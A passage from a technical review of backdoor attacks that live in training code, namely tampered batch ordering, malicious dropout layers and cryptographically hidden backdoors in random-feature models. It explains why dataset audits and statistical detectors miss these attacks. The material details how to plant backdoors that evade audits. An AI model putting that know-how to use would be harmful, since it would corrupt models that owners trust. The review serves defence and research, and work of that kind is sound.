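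When the attacker had access to the model, smaller batches worked better, as one would expect from a random search, because averages over fewer examples vary more. The gradients of 300 random batches of 128 are all fairly similar, so none is likely to resemble a poisoned one. AugMix worked better with larger batches because it adjusts the images, and a larger batch gives it more of them to adjust. The surrogate results follow neither pattern, and their differences may mean little because the spreads are around 20 points.

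### What the wide spread means

The ± figures are standard deviations across target classes, so they show how much the result depended on which class the attacker chose. With a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 19, the backdoor must have worked well for some classes and poorly for others. An attacker who has to choose the target label before training, without seeing the data, cannot tell how well the backdoor will work for that label.

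The attack also often made the model misclassify triggered pictures without producing the answer the attacker wanted. At a batch size of 64 with a surrogate, the model gave the attacker's answer on 49% of triggered pictures but was wrong on 78%, so at least 29% got a wrong answer that the attacker had not chosen.

The trigger accounts for some of this. It alters 30% of the picture, and normally trained models already misclassified 27% to 31% of pictures that carried it. The blind attack, by contrast, worked reliably with a single-pixel trigger. Shumailov and colleagues also tried a second pattern of the same strength, nine white lines across the top of the picture. Backdoor accuracy dropped to between 22% and 34% when the attacker had access to the model, and to between 16% and 18%, barely above chance, when the attacker did not. The ordering backdoor has worked well with only one of the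 two triggers they tested, and both were conspicuous.

Genuine examples can only approximate a poisoned gradient. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) points out that an attacker who starts from a malicious gradient has no guarantee that any data point produces it. In the ordering attack, the target gradient does come from actual images, but those images have triggers and false labels that the genuine data lack.

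Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how closely one genuine batch can imitate another in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They studied the case of model owners who falsify their training records to claim they used different examples. Much like the malicious loader, the methods they tested draw random batches and keep the closest match. The mismatch was often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding noise between two runs of the same computation.

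A mismatch of that size exposes a forged record, but it does not necessarily stop a backdoor. To lower the backdoor loss, a batch's gradient only needs a positive dot product with the backdoor gradient, which it can have even when the two gradients are far apart. The loader only has to find a few batches in a row that push the weights in roughly the right direction. That probably explains why 300 random candidates were enough and why the results were so uneven.

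A surrogate adds another approximation. ResNet-18 and VGG16 have different weights in different arrangements, so the attacker cannot compare their gradients directly and must assume that a batch that imitates the poisoned one in the surrogate will also do so in the victim's model. Shumailov and colleagues found that a surrogate worked as well as direct access for reshuffling, where it only has to rank examples by difficulty, but usually not for the backdoor.

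### The cost of the surrogate

The surrogate has to be trained on every batch used to train the victim's model, which adds a forward and a backward pass to each training step. A surrogate about as large as the victim's model roughly doubles the computation for the whole run. The blind attack needs no surrogate and can stay inactive until the end of the run.

Searching for ten batches, with 300 candidates for each, adds 3,000 gradient computations. That is about as many as two full passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at a batch size of 32, or nearly eight passes at 128. Shumailov and colleagues chose 300 candidates to balance the quality of the search against the computation it required.

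A small surrogate can be enough to cause crude damage. One attack ruined a ResNet-18 using LeNet-5, a much simpler network that could not learn the task nearly as well. There is no comparable evidence that a small surrogate is enough for a backdoor. The backdoor attack used a capable network as its surrogate and still lost accuracy. An attacker who wanted to backdoor a very large model this way might need a surrogate so large that the owner would notice the memory and time it used.

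### Later work

A brief search found no independent replication of the ordering backdoor and no rebuttal. *Augmentation Backdoors* is the closest to a follow-up, but it builds on the earlier paper's code and shares two of its authors. Averaged over 95 consecutive batches, its AugMix attack had a smaller gradient mismatch than reordering, which supports the idea that matching the gradient more closely makes a better backdoor.

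Rance and colleagues also report a 5.2% relative improvement over the ordering attack's best result, a gain of 4.7 percentage points from 91.03% to 95.77%. However, the two attacks ran under different conditions. The ordering attacker had direct access to a VGG16, while the AugMix attacker used a surrogate with the same architecture as the target ResNet-50. The AugMix attack also reduced clean accuracy by more than four percentage points.

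More recent work on ordering has examined damage to the main task. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) put a short, adversarially chosen sequence of examples at the start of training on a dataset of 60,000, without changing the examples or labels. Over five passes, accuracy fell only modestly. This is much milder than the collapse Shumailov and colleagues saw, but their loader controlled the order in every pass after the first. The two results are compatible, and neither concerns backdoors.

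For language models, the evidence on order comes from legitimate attempts to improve training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with structured orders, such as easy to hard. Reversing one of the helpful orders removed much of its benefit, so the direction mattered as well as the structure. The effects of order were strongest in the smallest models, with 14 to 70 million parameters, although some instability under random order remained up to 160 million. If malicious orders follow the same trend, they would have less effect on large models, but nobody appears to have tested this.

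In the image experiments, a loader could spend a first pass over the data collecting examples and training a surrogate before it began to attack. The language-model pretraining runs in that comparison used each text only once, so a loader would have to read ahead in storage, or train the surrogate on the early part of the data and attack during the rest.

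## Tampering with the random choices made during training

Training code randomly chooses the order of examples, the network's starting weights, the settings for each augmentation and, in many networks, the units that dropout switches off at each step. The starting weights are random because units that started out identical would get identical gradients and never learn different features. An attacker who controls these random choices can influence the model while the data, the labels and the loss formula all stay correct.

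Training code normally gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which computes the whole sequence from a seed. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) compared how popular machine learning frameworks choose the seed. PyTorch normally takes it from the operating system, JAX requires the user to supply it, and Keras by default uses the fixed text "global_seed". As far as they know, none of these frameworks runs a full battery of statistical tests on its generator.

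### Why no single draw looks wrong

If dropout switches off each of 20 units with probability one half, every pattern of on and off units has the same probability, about one in a million, including the pattern an attacker would pick. Nobody can therefore tell from a single draw that it was malicious. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) base their attacks on this fact and add that a dishonest cloud provider could always blame chance.

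A long series of draws can reveal the attack, but only to someone who has a record of them and knows what pattern to look for. For a small network, this record would take little storage, although Yuan and colleagues consider such records too resource-intensive. With 512 units in the layer and 128 pictures in a batch, storing one bit per unit for each picture takes 8 kilobytes a step, or about 35 megabytes for a 12-pass run on CIFAR-10. The bigger difficulty is that the machine running the tampered code would also write the record.

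Standard tests of randomness can miss an attack too. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the random numbers used to certify how well a trained model resists small changes to its input. Their generator led to false certificates but still passed the randomness tests that NIST suggests.

### Four attacks on dropout

Dropout keeps a network from relying too heavily on particular units. During training, it replaces each unit's output $h_i$ with

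$$h_i' = \frac{m_i h_i}{1-r}$$

where $m_i$ is 0 with probability $r$ and 1 otherwise. PyTorch's default for $r$ is 0.5. The division makes up for the missing units. When the finished model is in use, dropout is off and every unit takes part.

Yuan and colleagues let the attacker choose only which units to drop. The attacker must still drop the usual number and scale the others correctly, so checking the layer's inputs and outputs reveals nothing wrong. Making dropout predictable does little harm on its own. When the layer always dropped the first half of each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. The four attacks choose the units more carefully.

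The table gives recall and precision for a single class, in per cent. Recall is the share of the class's pictures that the model recognises, and precision is the share of the pictures it assigns to the class that belong there.

| Attack | What the dropout code must know | Target | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum activation | The values entering the layer | The whole model | CIFAR-10 accuracy 82.8 → 10.5 |
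| Sample dropping | The true labels | One chosen class | CIFAR-10 recall 84.5 → 0 |
| Neuron separation | The true labels | Precision or recall of one chosen class | CIFAR-100 precision 81.7 → 47.1 |
| Blind neuron separation | The values entering the layer | Precision of a class the attacker cannot choose | CIFAR-10 precision 88.4 → 41.8 |

The minimum activation attack drops the units with the highest values. These units carry most of the information that distinguishes one class from another, and the weights that feed them are not updated while they are dropped. The models' accuracy fell to about chance. When the dropout rate was 0.1 instead of 0.5, the attack had too few units to drop, and accuracy largely recovered.

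Sample dropping switches off every unit for pictures of the target class, then drops random units for other pictures until it reaches the required number of dropped units. The later layers learn almost nothing about the class. Overall accuracy fell by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10, where the class makes up a tenth of the data, but by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, where it makes up a hundredth, although recall for the class again fell to zero. The attack has to drop nearly all the units for each target picture, because letting through a tenth of them almost restored recall on MNIST.

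Neuron separation, a more subtle attack, reserves a tenth of the layer's units and drops them for every picture except a handful from the target class. The reserved units learn to raise that class's score and are never trained on a picture for which this would be wrong. Once dropout is off, they raise the score for every input, and the remaining units only partly offset this. On CIFAR-10, the reserved units needed to be trained on only about six pictures in the whole run.

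The CIFAR-100 result in the table overstates the attack's typical effect, because it compares the best of five attacked runs with the average of five clean ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best model, which a cloud provider can do but someone who tampers with a library cannot. Better evidence comes from a CIFAR-10 experiment averaged over five runs, in which ten pictures shown during a single early pass lowered precision by about 20%.

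The blind version doesn't use labels, which is a narrower meaning of "blind" than in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack. It relies on pictures of the same class producing similar values late in the network. The code groups these values, waits for a group of at least ten, and passes those pictures to the reserved units in one batch. Each of 12 runs was attacked during a different pass, and in 11 of them the precision of the affected class fell by 3 to 47 points. The two runs with the largest falls also lost 7.6 and 9.4 points of overall accuracy, which an owner with an accuracy target would probably notice.

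All four attacks ran inside a modified PyTorch dropout layer, placed near the output of a small image classifier. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that modifying this layer takes about as much access as changing the framework itself. They suggest that tampering with the random number generator alone might be enough, but have not tried it. Each of the four attacks needs either the labels or the values in the network, and a generator normally has access to neither.

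### Sabotage without a trigger

These attacks sabotage the model without planting a backdoor, so the damage affects ordinary inputs. The owner can find it by measuring precision and recall for each class, although it may not show in overall accuracy.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the target class was apples, one of 100 classes with 100 pictures each in the standard test set. The attacked model had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 47.1% on this class, so it labelled about 208 pictures as apples, 110 of them wrongly. The clean model made about 18 such mistakes. The 92 extra mistakes are less than 1% of the test set, and the attacked model's overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the clean average of 60.9%.

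An attacker could still benefit from such a model. If the favoured class is "harmless", a filter for uploaded images will let more harmful ones through, but the attacker cannot decide which ones. In the ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker chose examples instead of units and did have that control.

### A backdoor in random weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in at least one simple kind of model by altering only the randomness used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in the same 2022 paper that describes their signature-based backdoor. The guarantee against detection is stronger here, because it holds even when an auditor has the training data and every weight.

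The proof concerns random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random and never change. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

where an honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and each $b_i$ evenly between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$.

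A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $v$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot v$ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −1.5. Adding $v$ to any input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x+v) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

The whole sum changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. The trainer does everything else honestly, on exactly the data he received.

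The tampered weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along $v$, but are ordinary Gaussian numbers in directions perpendicular to $v$. An efficient test that distinguished them from untampered weights would solve Continuous Learning With Errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these lattice problems being hard. Revealing the random draws to the client does not help it detect the tampering, because the draws themselves pass every efficient test.

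### What the theorem requires

The theorem holds for any distribution of data under three conditions. The lattice problems must be as hard as cryptographers believe, and the auditor's computing time must grow at most polynomially with the size of the model. The output weights must also keep every valid input a minimum distance from the decision boundary, so that small errors in the cosines cannot change the result.

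The trigger can be small. For inputs of $d$ numbers and any whole number $c$, the vector $v$ changes at most $d^{1/c}$ of them and has length $2d^{1/2c}$. If $d$ is 10,000, at most 100 numbers change when $c = 2$ and at most 10 when $c = 4$. However, the guarantee describes behavior as $d$ grows. In the $c = 4$ example, the hidden problem has ten dimensions, and the theorem does not imply that a problem of that size is hard.

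The attacker also adds the same $v$ every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find $v$ and use the backdoor.

The theorem establishes much less about ordinary deep networks. With random Fourier features, the random draws are the finished first-layer weights, so whoever controls the draws chooses those weights. A deep network's random weights are only a starting point, which thousands of training steps then change. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind can survive gradient descent. They do show that any network can be rebuilt as three copies with a majority vote so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged, but an auditor could see the copies.

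They also sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one random hidden layer of ReLUs, the simple units common in deep learning. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that this backdoor's guarantee is weaker because, as the network grows, an auditor's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero more slowly than cryptographers normally require. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to deeper networks, again by hiding the backdoor in a random Gaussian projection.

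*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements the original construction with ordinary scientific software. On inputs of 64 numbers, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. The secret vector reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, and 99.9% with better parameters. A random vector reversed about half, so it disrupted the classifier but gave no control over it.

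Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the tests were general-purpose and they did not try to search for the secret vector. They also warn that their small models may not be cryptographically secure. They show that the backdoor is easy to build, but the argument that it is hard to find still depends on the lattice assumption.

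### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing, which averages the model's answers over several copies of an input, each with random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, inputs with and without the trigger get nearly the same answer. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the owner will use can choose a larger trigger.

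Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify a further weakness. An attacker who cares about one particular input can corrupt the model's answers on everything near it, which makes averaging those answers useless. Their method instead queries the model far from the suspect input. They illustrate this with a program meant to add numbers modulo $n$ that is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and has the program add the two results. Each of the three answers is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final one is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority makes errors rare. An error planted at $x + y$ has no effect because the user never asks the program to add $x$ and $y$ directly.

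The same approach provably works on models if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. For another class of tasks, which includes those that a shallow decision tree can solve, the approach produces a complete clean model. The assumptions concern only the task, so the attacker cannot make them false by tampering with the model. But no such simple formula is known for recognising objects in photographs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

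### Committing to a seed in advance

Another remedy is to prevent the trainer from choosing the random numbers. The client and the trainer agree on a generator and a seed before training, and anyone can later regenerate the numbers and check that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the client supply the randomness, that the trainer prove he sampled it correctly, or that several servers generate it jointly. The joint method is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

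Checking the random choices takes little compute with random Fourier features, because the first-layer weights are still in the finished model. In a deep network, an auditor can't tell from the finished weights which units dropout switched off at each step, so checking those choices requires repeating the training run or having a proof of the whole computation.

A trainer who picks the random seed himself can try a million seeds and keep the one that suits him best, which gives him a one-in-a-million outcome of honest training. That might be enough to favour one class slightly, but it would not produce the Fourier backdoor. Even if $g_i \cdot v$ only had to be within 0.1 of a half-integer, an honest draw would meet that condition one time in five, and all 1,200 features in Collins and colleagues' model would meet it together about once in $10^{839}$ attempts.

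If the seed is public before training, anyone can work out the starting weights, the batch order and the dropout choices, as Prabhu and colleagues point out, and could plan a data poisoning attack around them. The parties can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the seed beforehand, which fixes the seed without disclosing it, and revealing the seed after training.

Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. Disclosing the seed for this noise is unsafe, even late, because anyone who learns it can subtract the noise. The seed therefore has to stay secret from everyone except perhaps a trusted auditor. Prabhu and colleagues found that TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning, derives the seed from the server's clock. An attacker who knows the start time to within ten seconds has only about ten million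 seeds to try.

A fixed seed also ties the parties to particular software and hardware. PyTorch uses different generators on CPUs and GPUs, so the same seed gives different numbers on each. Proving the computation was correct takes considerably more work than the training itself. The arrangement suits only clients who know exactly which algorithm they want, but many hire a trainer for the trainer's expertise.

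The training code must also use the agreed numbers. Yuan and colleagues propose generating random numbers either inside secure hardware that signs them or with verifiable random functions, which produce a proof with each number. Both defences assume that the attacker has corrupted only the source of randomness and not the framework. A dropout layer like the one in their experiments could accept correctly signed numbers, ignore them and drop whichever units the attacker wanted.

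## Why auditing the dataset cannot reveal tampered training code

The tampered loss functions, augmentation routines, data loaders and dropout layers described so far work on a dataset that nobody has altered. An owner who worries about backdoors may still start with the dataset, because most published attacks alter it and because people can check pictures and labels more easily than millions of weights. A dataset audit inspects the stored training data by eye, with statistics, or through records of where each example came from. It can find poisoned examples but not tampered training code, because its result is the same whether or not the code was tampered with.

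### The argument

A trained model depends on the stored dataset $D$, the training code $C$ (including its settings) and the random draws $R$:

$$\theta = F(D, C, R)$$

An audit of the dataset depends on $D$ alone, apart from random choices of its own, such as which examples to look at. In a training-code attack, the attacker replaces $C$ with $C'$ and leaves $D$ as it was. The model changes from $F(D, C, R)$ to $F(D, C', R)$, but the auditor examines exactly the same data as before. Therefore

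$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{tampered code}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{clean code}).$$

An audit's detection rate for this attack equals its false-alarm rate. If an audit flags 5% of clean datasets, it will also flag 5% of the datasets used with tampered training code. Making the audit stricter raises both rates equally. An owner who put the chance of tampered code at 1% before the audit should still put it at 1% afterwards, whatever the result.

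The equation compares two training jobs on the same data. If attackers preferred certain kinds of dataset, such as medical scans, having that kind of data would be weak evidence of an attack. But the owner doesn't need an audit to know what kind of data he has.

### Looking at examples at random

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of a large dataset, and an inspector who can recognise poisoned examples checks 300 examples chosen at random. The chance that all 300 are clean is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the inspector finds at least one poisoned example about 95% of the time. If the attacker instead tampers with the training code, the stored dataset contains no poisoned examples, so the inspector would find none even by checking all of it.

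Random inspection also works badly against small poisoning attacks, but in that case inspecting more data helps. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) found that three poisoned pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 were enough for a model to start learning a very simple backdoor. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of the three less than 2% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one, an inspector would have to look at about 31,600 pictures. For the largest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the inspector would have to read roughly 1.9 million documents, assuming that the 250 poisoned ones were of average length. An owner with enough staff or software could inspect that many.

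### How much the data leave open

Auditing the dataset cannot reveal tampered training code because the data alone do not determine the model. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which models were trained on identical data with identical computation and only the order of the examples differed. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy, while random order led to 0.30%. Few tasks can depend on order this strongly, and the fixed orders helped the model instead of sabotaging it. Still, the experiment shows that someone with a complete copy of the training data may know very little about what a model has learned.

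The same preprint claims that the effect of order is invisible to "all existing data auditing methods", because every example is legitimate and the distribution of the data stays the same. For audits of stored data, this follows from the argument above. The claim is too broad if it includes audits that record the order in which a training job uses its examples, since a fixed order would stand out in that record.

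Fine-tuning adds another input, the weights of the pretrained model. A dataset audit does not examine these weights either, so it would also miss a backdoor that came with the pretrained model.

### Hashes and provenance records

An owner can keep a provenance record of each example's source and a hash of the whole dataset, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel. Accurate records and a matching hash are strong evidence that nobody has tampered with the stored data. But both checks can pass during a training-code attack, because they confirm only that $D$ is the dataset the owner meant to use and provide no information about $C$.

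Dataset audits and hashes can help in borderline cases where tampering with the code leads to training on poisoned data, provided the owner checks the data used in training. An audit of saved augmented examples could find false labels that an audit of the original dataset would miss, and a hash of the files the job opened would reveal that a changed configuration file had sent it to a different dataset.

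According to Shumailov and colleagues, code that manipulates batches could also run in the systems that store and deliver the data, such as the operating system that handles file requests, the disk itself or the manager of a distributed storage system. In a large project, these parts may belong to different organisations. An auditor who reads the dataset through one of them also relies on its code. In the ordering attack, however, even an accurate copy of everything the storage system delivered would contain only genuine examples with correct labels.

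### Statistical tests for a poisoned group

Some audits inspect the suspect dataset and also train a network on it. A person may not notice a poisoned example, but a network that has learned the backdoor processes it differently from genuine examples with the same label. For instance, the network classifies a real speed-limit sign by its shape and digits, but uses the sticker to classify a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

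Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) turned this difference into a test in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The auditor trains a network on the dataset, runs every training example through the trained network and records the values in the last hidden layer. For each class, the auditor then reduces these values to ten numbers per example and uses a standard clustering algorithm to split the examples into two groups.

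The algorithm produces two groups even if the class is clean, so the auditor has to check whether one of them is poisoned. The auditor can compare their sizes. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 15% of the examples labelled 0 in MNIST, the groups contained 85% and 15% of the class. In the clean version, they contained 47% and 53%. More reliably, the auditor can train a new network without one of the groups and use it to classify the examples left out. The new network assigned the stored label to only 1% of the poisoned group, compared with 96% of a clean group.

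When a tenth of each class was poisoned, the method separated poisoned from genuine digits with 99.97% accuracy. Grouping the raw pixels in the same way achieved only 58.61%, so the method relied on the trained network. Chen and colleagues also poisoned a set of film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method put 479 of the reviews labelled negative into a separate group, in which the signature was the most prominent word.

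These results come from datasets in which at least a tenth of a class was poisoned. The three pictures in the CIFAR-10 example would make up 0.06% of a class, and Chen and colleagues did not test shares anywhere near that small. They also assume that the attacker "cannot manipulate the training process or final model".

Suppose the film reviews are clean, and tampered loss code adds the signature to copies of them during training. An auditor who trains his network with clean code gets the same result as he would without an attack. If he trains it with the tampered code, his network contains the backdoor, but he then runs only the stored reviews through it, and none of them has the signature. The copies that would have formed a separate group existed only in memory during training, so both of his groups consist of genuine reviews.

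In that second case, the audit's result depends on the training code as well as the data, so its detection rate no longer has to equal its false-alarm rate. The tampered code changes the network's weights and may shift the groups slightly, but there is no reason to expect the shift to look like poisoning, except perhaps with a semantic trigger. If a few stored reviews mention Ed Wood and have negative labels, the backdoored network will tend to rate them positive, and someone examining its mistakes on the training set might notice the name. But that would be a test of the model rather than the dataset, and a handful of reviews is unlikely to form a group of its own.

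Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the poisoned group with linear algebra. Their method also trains a network on the dataset and takes a list of numbers $r_i$ from one of its later layers for each example $i$. Within each class, it computes the average $\bar r$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the examples vary most. The score of an example is

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

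If a class contains a small group that differs from the rest in a consistent way, $v$ tends to point towards that group, and its members get high scores. The auditor estimates the maximum number of poisoned examples a class could contain, removes 1.5 times that number of the highest-scoring examples from every class, and retrains.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures could make a model misclassify more than 90% of triggered pictures. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, removing the high scorers reduced that rate to within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data. They also prove a condition under which the method works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of a class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the averages of the genuine and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The scores can separate the groups if

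$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The squared distance between the averages must be at least $120\sigma^2$ when 5% of a class is poisoned, and at least $1{,}200\sigma^2$ when only 0.5% is, so a smaller poisoned group must be farther from the clean data. With tampered code, the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ is zero, so there is no second group whose distance the auditor could measure.

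The method removes examples even from a clean dataset. If the auditor allows for 250 poisoned pictures per class, the method removes 375 from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A victim of tampered code who followed this procedure would discard 3,750 genuine pictures and then retrain on the rest with the same tampered code, which would implant the backdoor again.

Both methods also sometimes miss poisoned data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, with a threshold that should have flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, the method flagged none of the poisoned pictures, and in the best case it flagged almost half. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that grouping examples by a network's internal values works poorly on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a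 single pixel. Tran and colleagues had more success with spectral signatures in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which included single-pixel triggers.

Better statistics may fix such failures, because the poisoned examples are in the dataset. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies how to improve the method for models that take source code as input. Its procedure still begins by training a model on the stored dataset and scoring the examples in it, so tuning it would not help against an attack that adds no poisoned examples to the dataset.

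Research on backdoor defences has largely followed the same pattern. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate such defences, analysed 183 of them and divides the field by stage: cleaning the data before training, robust learning during training, and inspecting the model afterwards. It acknowledges that attackers can manipulate the training process, but none of these categories is about checking the training code.

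### Comparing with models trained on clean data

A defender can also train shadow models on data known to be clean and compare the suspect model with them. If the suspect model behaves differently, something may have gone wrong in its training. This works against data poisoning because the shadow models never see the poisoned examples.

Comparing a suspect model with shadow models does not work against tampered code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out in their work on the blind attack that the same code also implants the backdoor in the shadow models, however clean their data. The defender then compares one backdoored model with others and may conclude that the suspect model is normal. Some detectors also need many examples of backdoored inputs to learn from, and a training-code attack leaves none for the defender to collect.

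If the defender trains the shadow models with an independent, clean copy of the code, those models will not have the backdoor, and the comparison becomes meaningful again. But this requires code the defender can trust, and a defender who has such code could use it to train the real model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also observe that owners who train their own models on trusted data have no reason to use existing defences, because these are meant for untrusted data or an untrusted trainer. A clean audit could therefore do some harm if it persuades an owner that no further checks are needed.

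### Measuring how many examples an attacker must corrupt

*Mithridates* measures how much of the training data an attacker would have to poison before the model learned a backdoor, rather than searching for an attack. It does not examine the training code, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe it as auditing a training pipeline, which may suggest that it does.

The engineer poisons a small share of the data with an easy backdoor, trains the model and measures the backdoor accuracy. The trigger is a random pattern that covers 5% of the input. A real attacker would gain nothing from a trigger this large, because a patch of that size can fool an untampered model anyway. The engineer repeats this with different shares. The resistance point is roughly the share at which backdoor accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values. Realistic backdoors, with smaller triggers or more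 complicated tasks, need more poisoned examples, so the easy backdoor gives a cautious estimate.

The second step is to search for training settings, such as step size, batch size and deliberate label noise, that raise the resistance point without losing much accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the search raised it from 0.006% to 0.032% of the dataset (from 3 pictures to 16), and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. On ImageNet, it rose from 0.004% to 0.010% (from about 51 pictures to 128), and accuracy fell from 57.9% to 54.6%.

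These figures are useful only if each poisoned example takes the attacker effort, for instance creating accounts on the website that supplies the data. An attacker who controls the loss computation can make as many triggered examples as he wants, so raising the resistance point from 51 pictures to 128 would hardly hinder him. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned an ImageNet model with the blind attack, the tampered code added a backdoor loss to every batch of 128 pictures, so within a few batches the model had trained on more than 128 triggered copies.

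Three years after publishing the blind attack, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov excluded attacks on the supply chain and the training infrastructure from the scope of *Mithridates* and assumed that training takes place in a trusted environment.

Their results suggest that their method would miss a backdoor in the training code, even though it runs the real code. A model can learn several backdoors at once, and they found that one already present in the data did not disturb the measurement unless its trigger matched the test trigger. A backdoor from the code would presumably go unnoticed in the same way, although they did not test this.

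### Auditing the data as the training job uses them

In many training-code attacks, poisoned examples exist briefly in the memory of the machine that trains the model. An auditor could record the data as batches leave the data loader or as inputs enter the model, then compare it with the stored dataset. The table shows what the auditor could see at each point.

| Attack | Stored data | Batches leaving the loader | Inputs reaching the model |
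|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poisoned examples | The same poisoned examples | Poisoned inputs, usually without their labels |
| Augmentation that changes labels | Nothing | Labels that differ from the stored ones | Transformed pictures, usually without their labels |
| Chosen augmentation parameters | Nothing | Plausible pictures with correct labels, but unusual parameters | The same pictures |
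| Batch order | Nothing | Genuine examples in an unusual order or with repeats | The same examples |
| Loss tampering | Nothing | Nothing | Triggered copies, in an extra pass through the model |
| Dropout | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

(The middle column assumes that augmentation runs inside the loader. Some projects augment their pictures later, on the graphics card.)

This kind of audit partly answers the argument, because it examines what the code does with the data. It works best against augmentation that changes labels. If every example keeps its dataset index, a short program can compare each label with the stored one. Rance and colleagues suggest checking the labels in the augmented data, but note that this is less effective for CutMix, because genuine CutMix changes labels too. The auditor would have to work out which label it would have produced. Their tampered generator leaves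 the labels unchanged, so somebody has to look at the images.

When the attacker chooses AugMix's parameters, each picture is still one that the genuine routine could have produced. The genuine routine draws its blending weights from known probability distributions, so an auditor with a record of the weights might be able to tell that they do not fit those distributions. Rance and colleagues did not test this, and their attack lasted only ten batches, so an auditor would have limited evidence.

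A record of example numbers would reveal more about batch order. An untampered loader normally delivers each example once per pass, whereas the ordering backdoor repeats some examples and omits others. If the owner fixed the random seed, he could also regenerate the correct order with a clean copy of the loader and check whether the record matches it exactly. Shumailov and colleagues similarly recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select batches and examples came from.

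A tampered loss computation receives ordinary batches and makes its triggered copies afterwards, so a record taken at the loader doesn't include the copies. The auditor can see them only by recording when the loss code runs the model on them. Suppose the code attacks only 1,000 batches in a run of 1.8 million. An auditor who recorded 300 batches at random would have about a 15% chance of including an attacked one. A 95% chance would require recording about 5,400, which is feasible for software. But some tampered loss functions make no examples. For example, the penalty that Song and colleagues used to store training images in the signs of the weights would leave no trace in any column of the table.

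Dropout attacks also leave no trace in the training data. Yuan and colleagues imagine a data scientist at a social media company who records the inputs and outputs of the main operations in her training job. She confirms that the training data are authentic and that each operation gave a permissible result, and she tests the finished model on new data. None of these checks reveals the attack, because the attacker influences only which units dropout switches off.

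An auditor also needs more than a list of hashes to compare the record with the dataset. Augmentation changes nearly every picture at random, so the hash of a picture in a batch will rarely match the hash of any stored picture, even if nobody has tampered with the code. The auditor has to record the random settings, apply the same transformations to the stored pictures with trusted code, and compare the results with the record.

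A more basic difficulty is that the record may be false. The parts of a training job usually run in one process and share its memory, so tampered code in one part can alter the logger or what it writes. The auditor can protect the logger by moving it to another machine, such as the server that stores the data, but there it can record only which stored examples the job requests, not the false labels or triggered copies that the code makes later.

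An owner who records data inside the training job is checking a running program and has to protect that check from the program.

### What dataset audits are still good for

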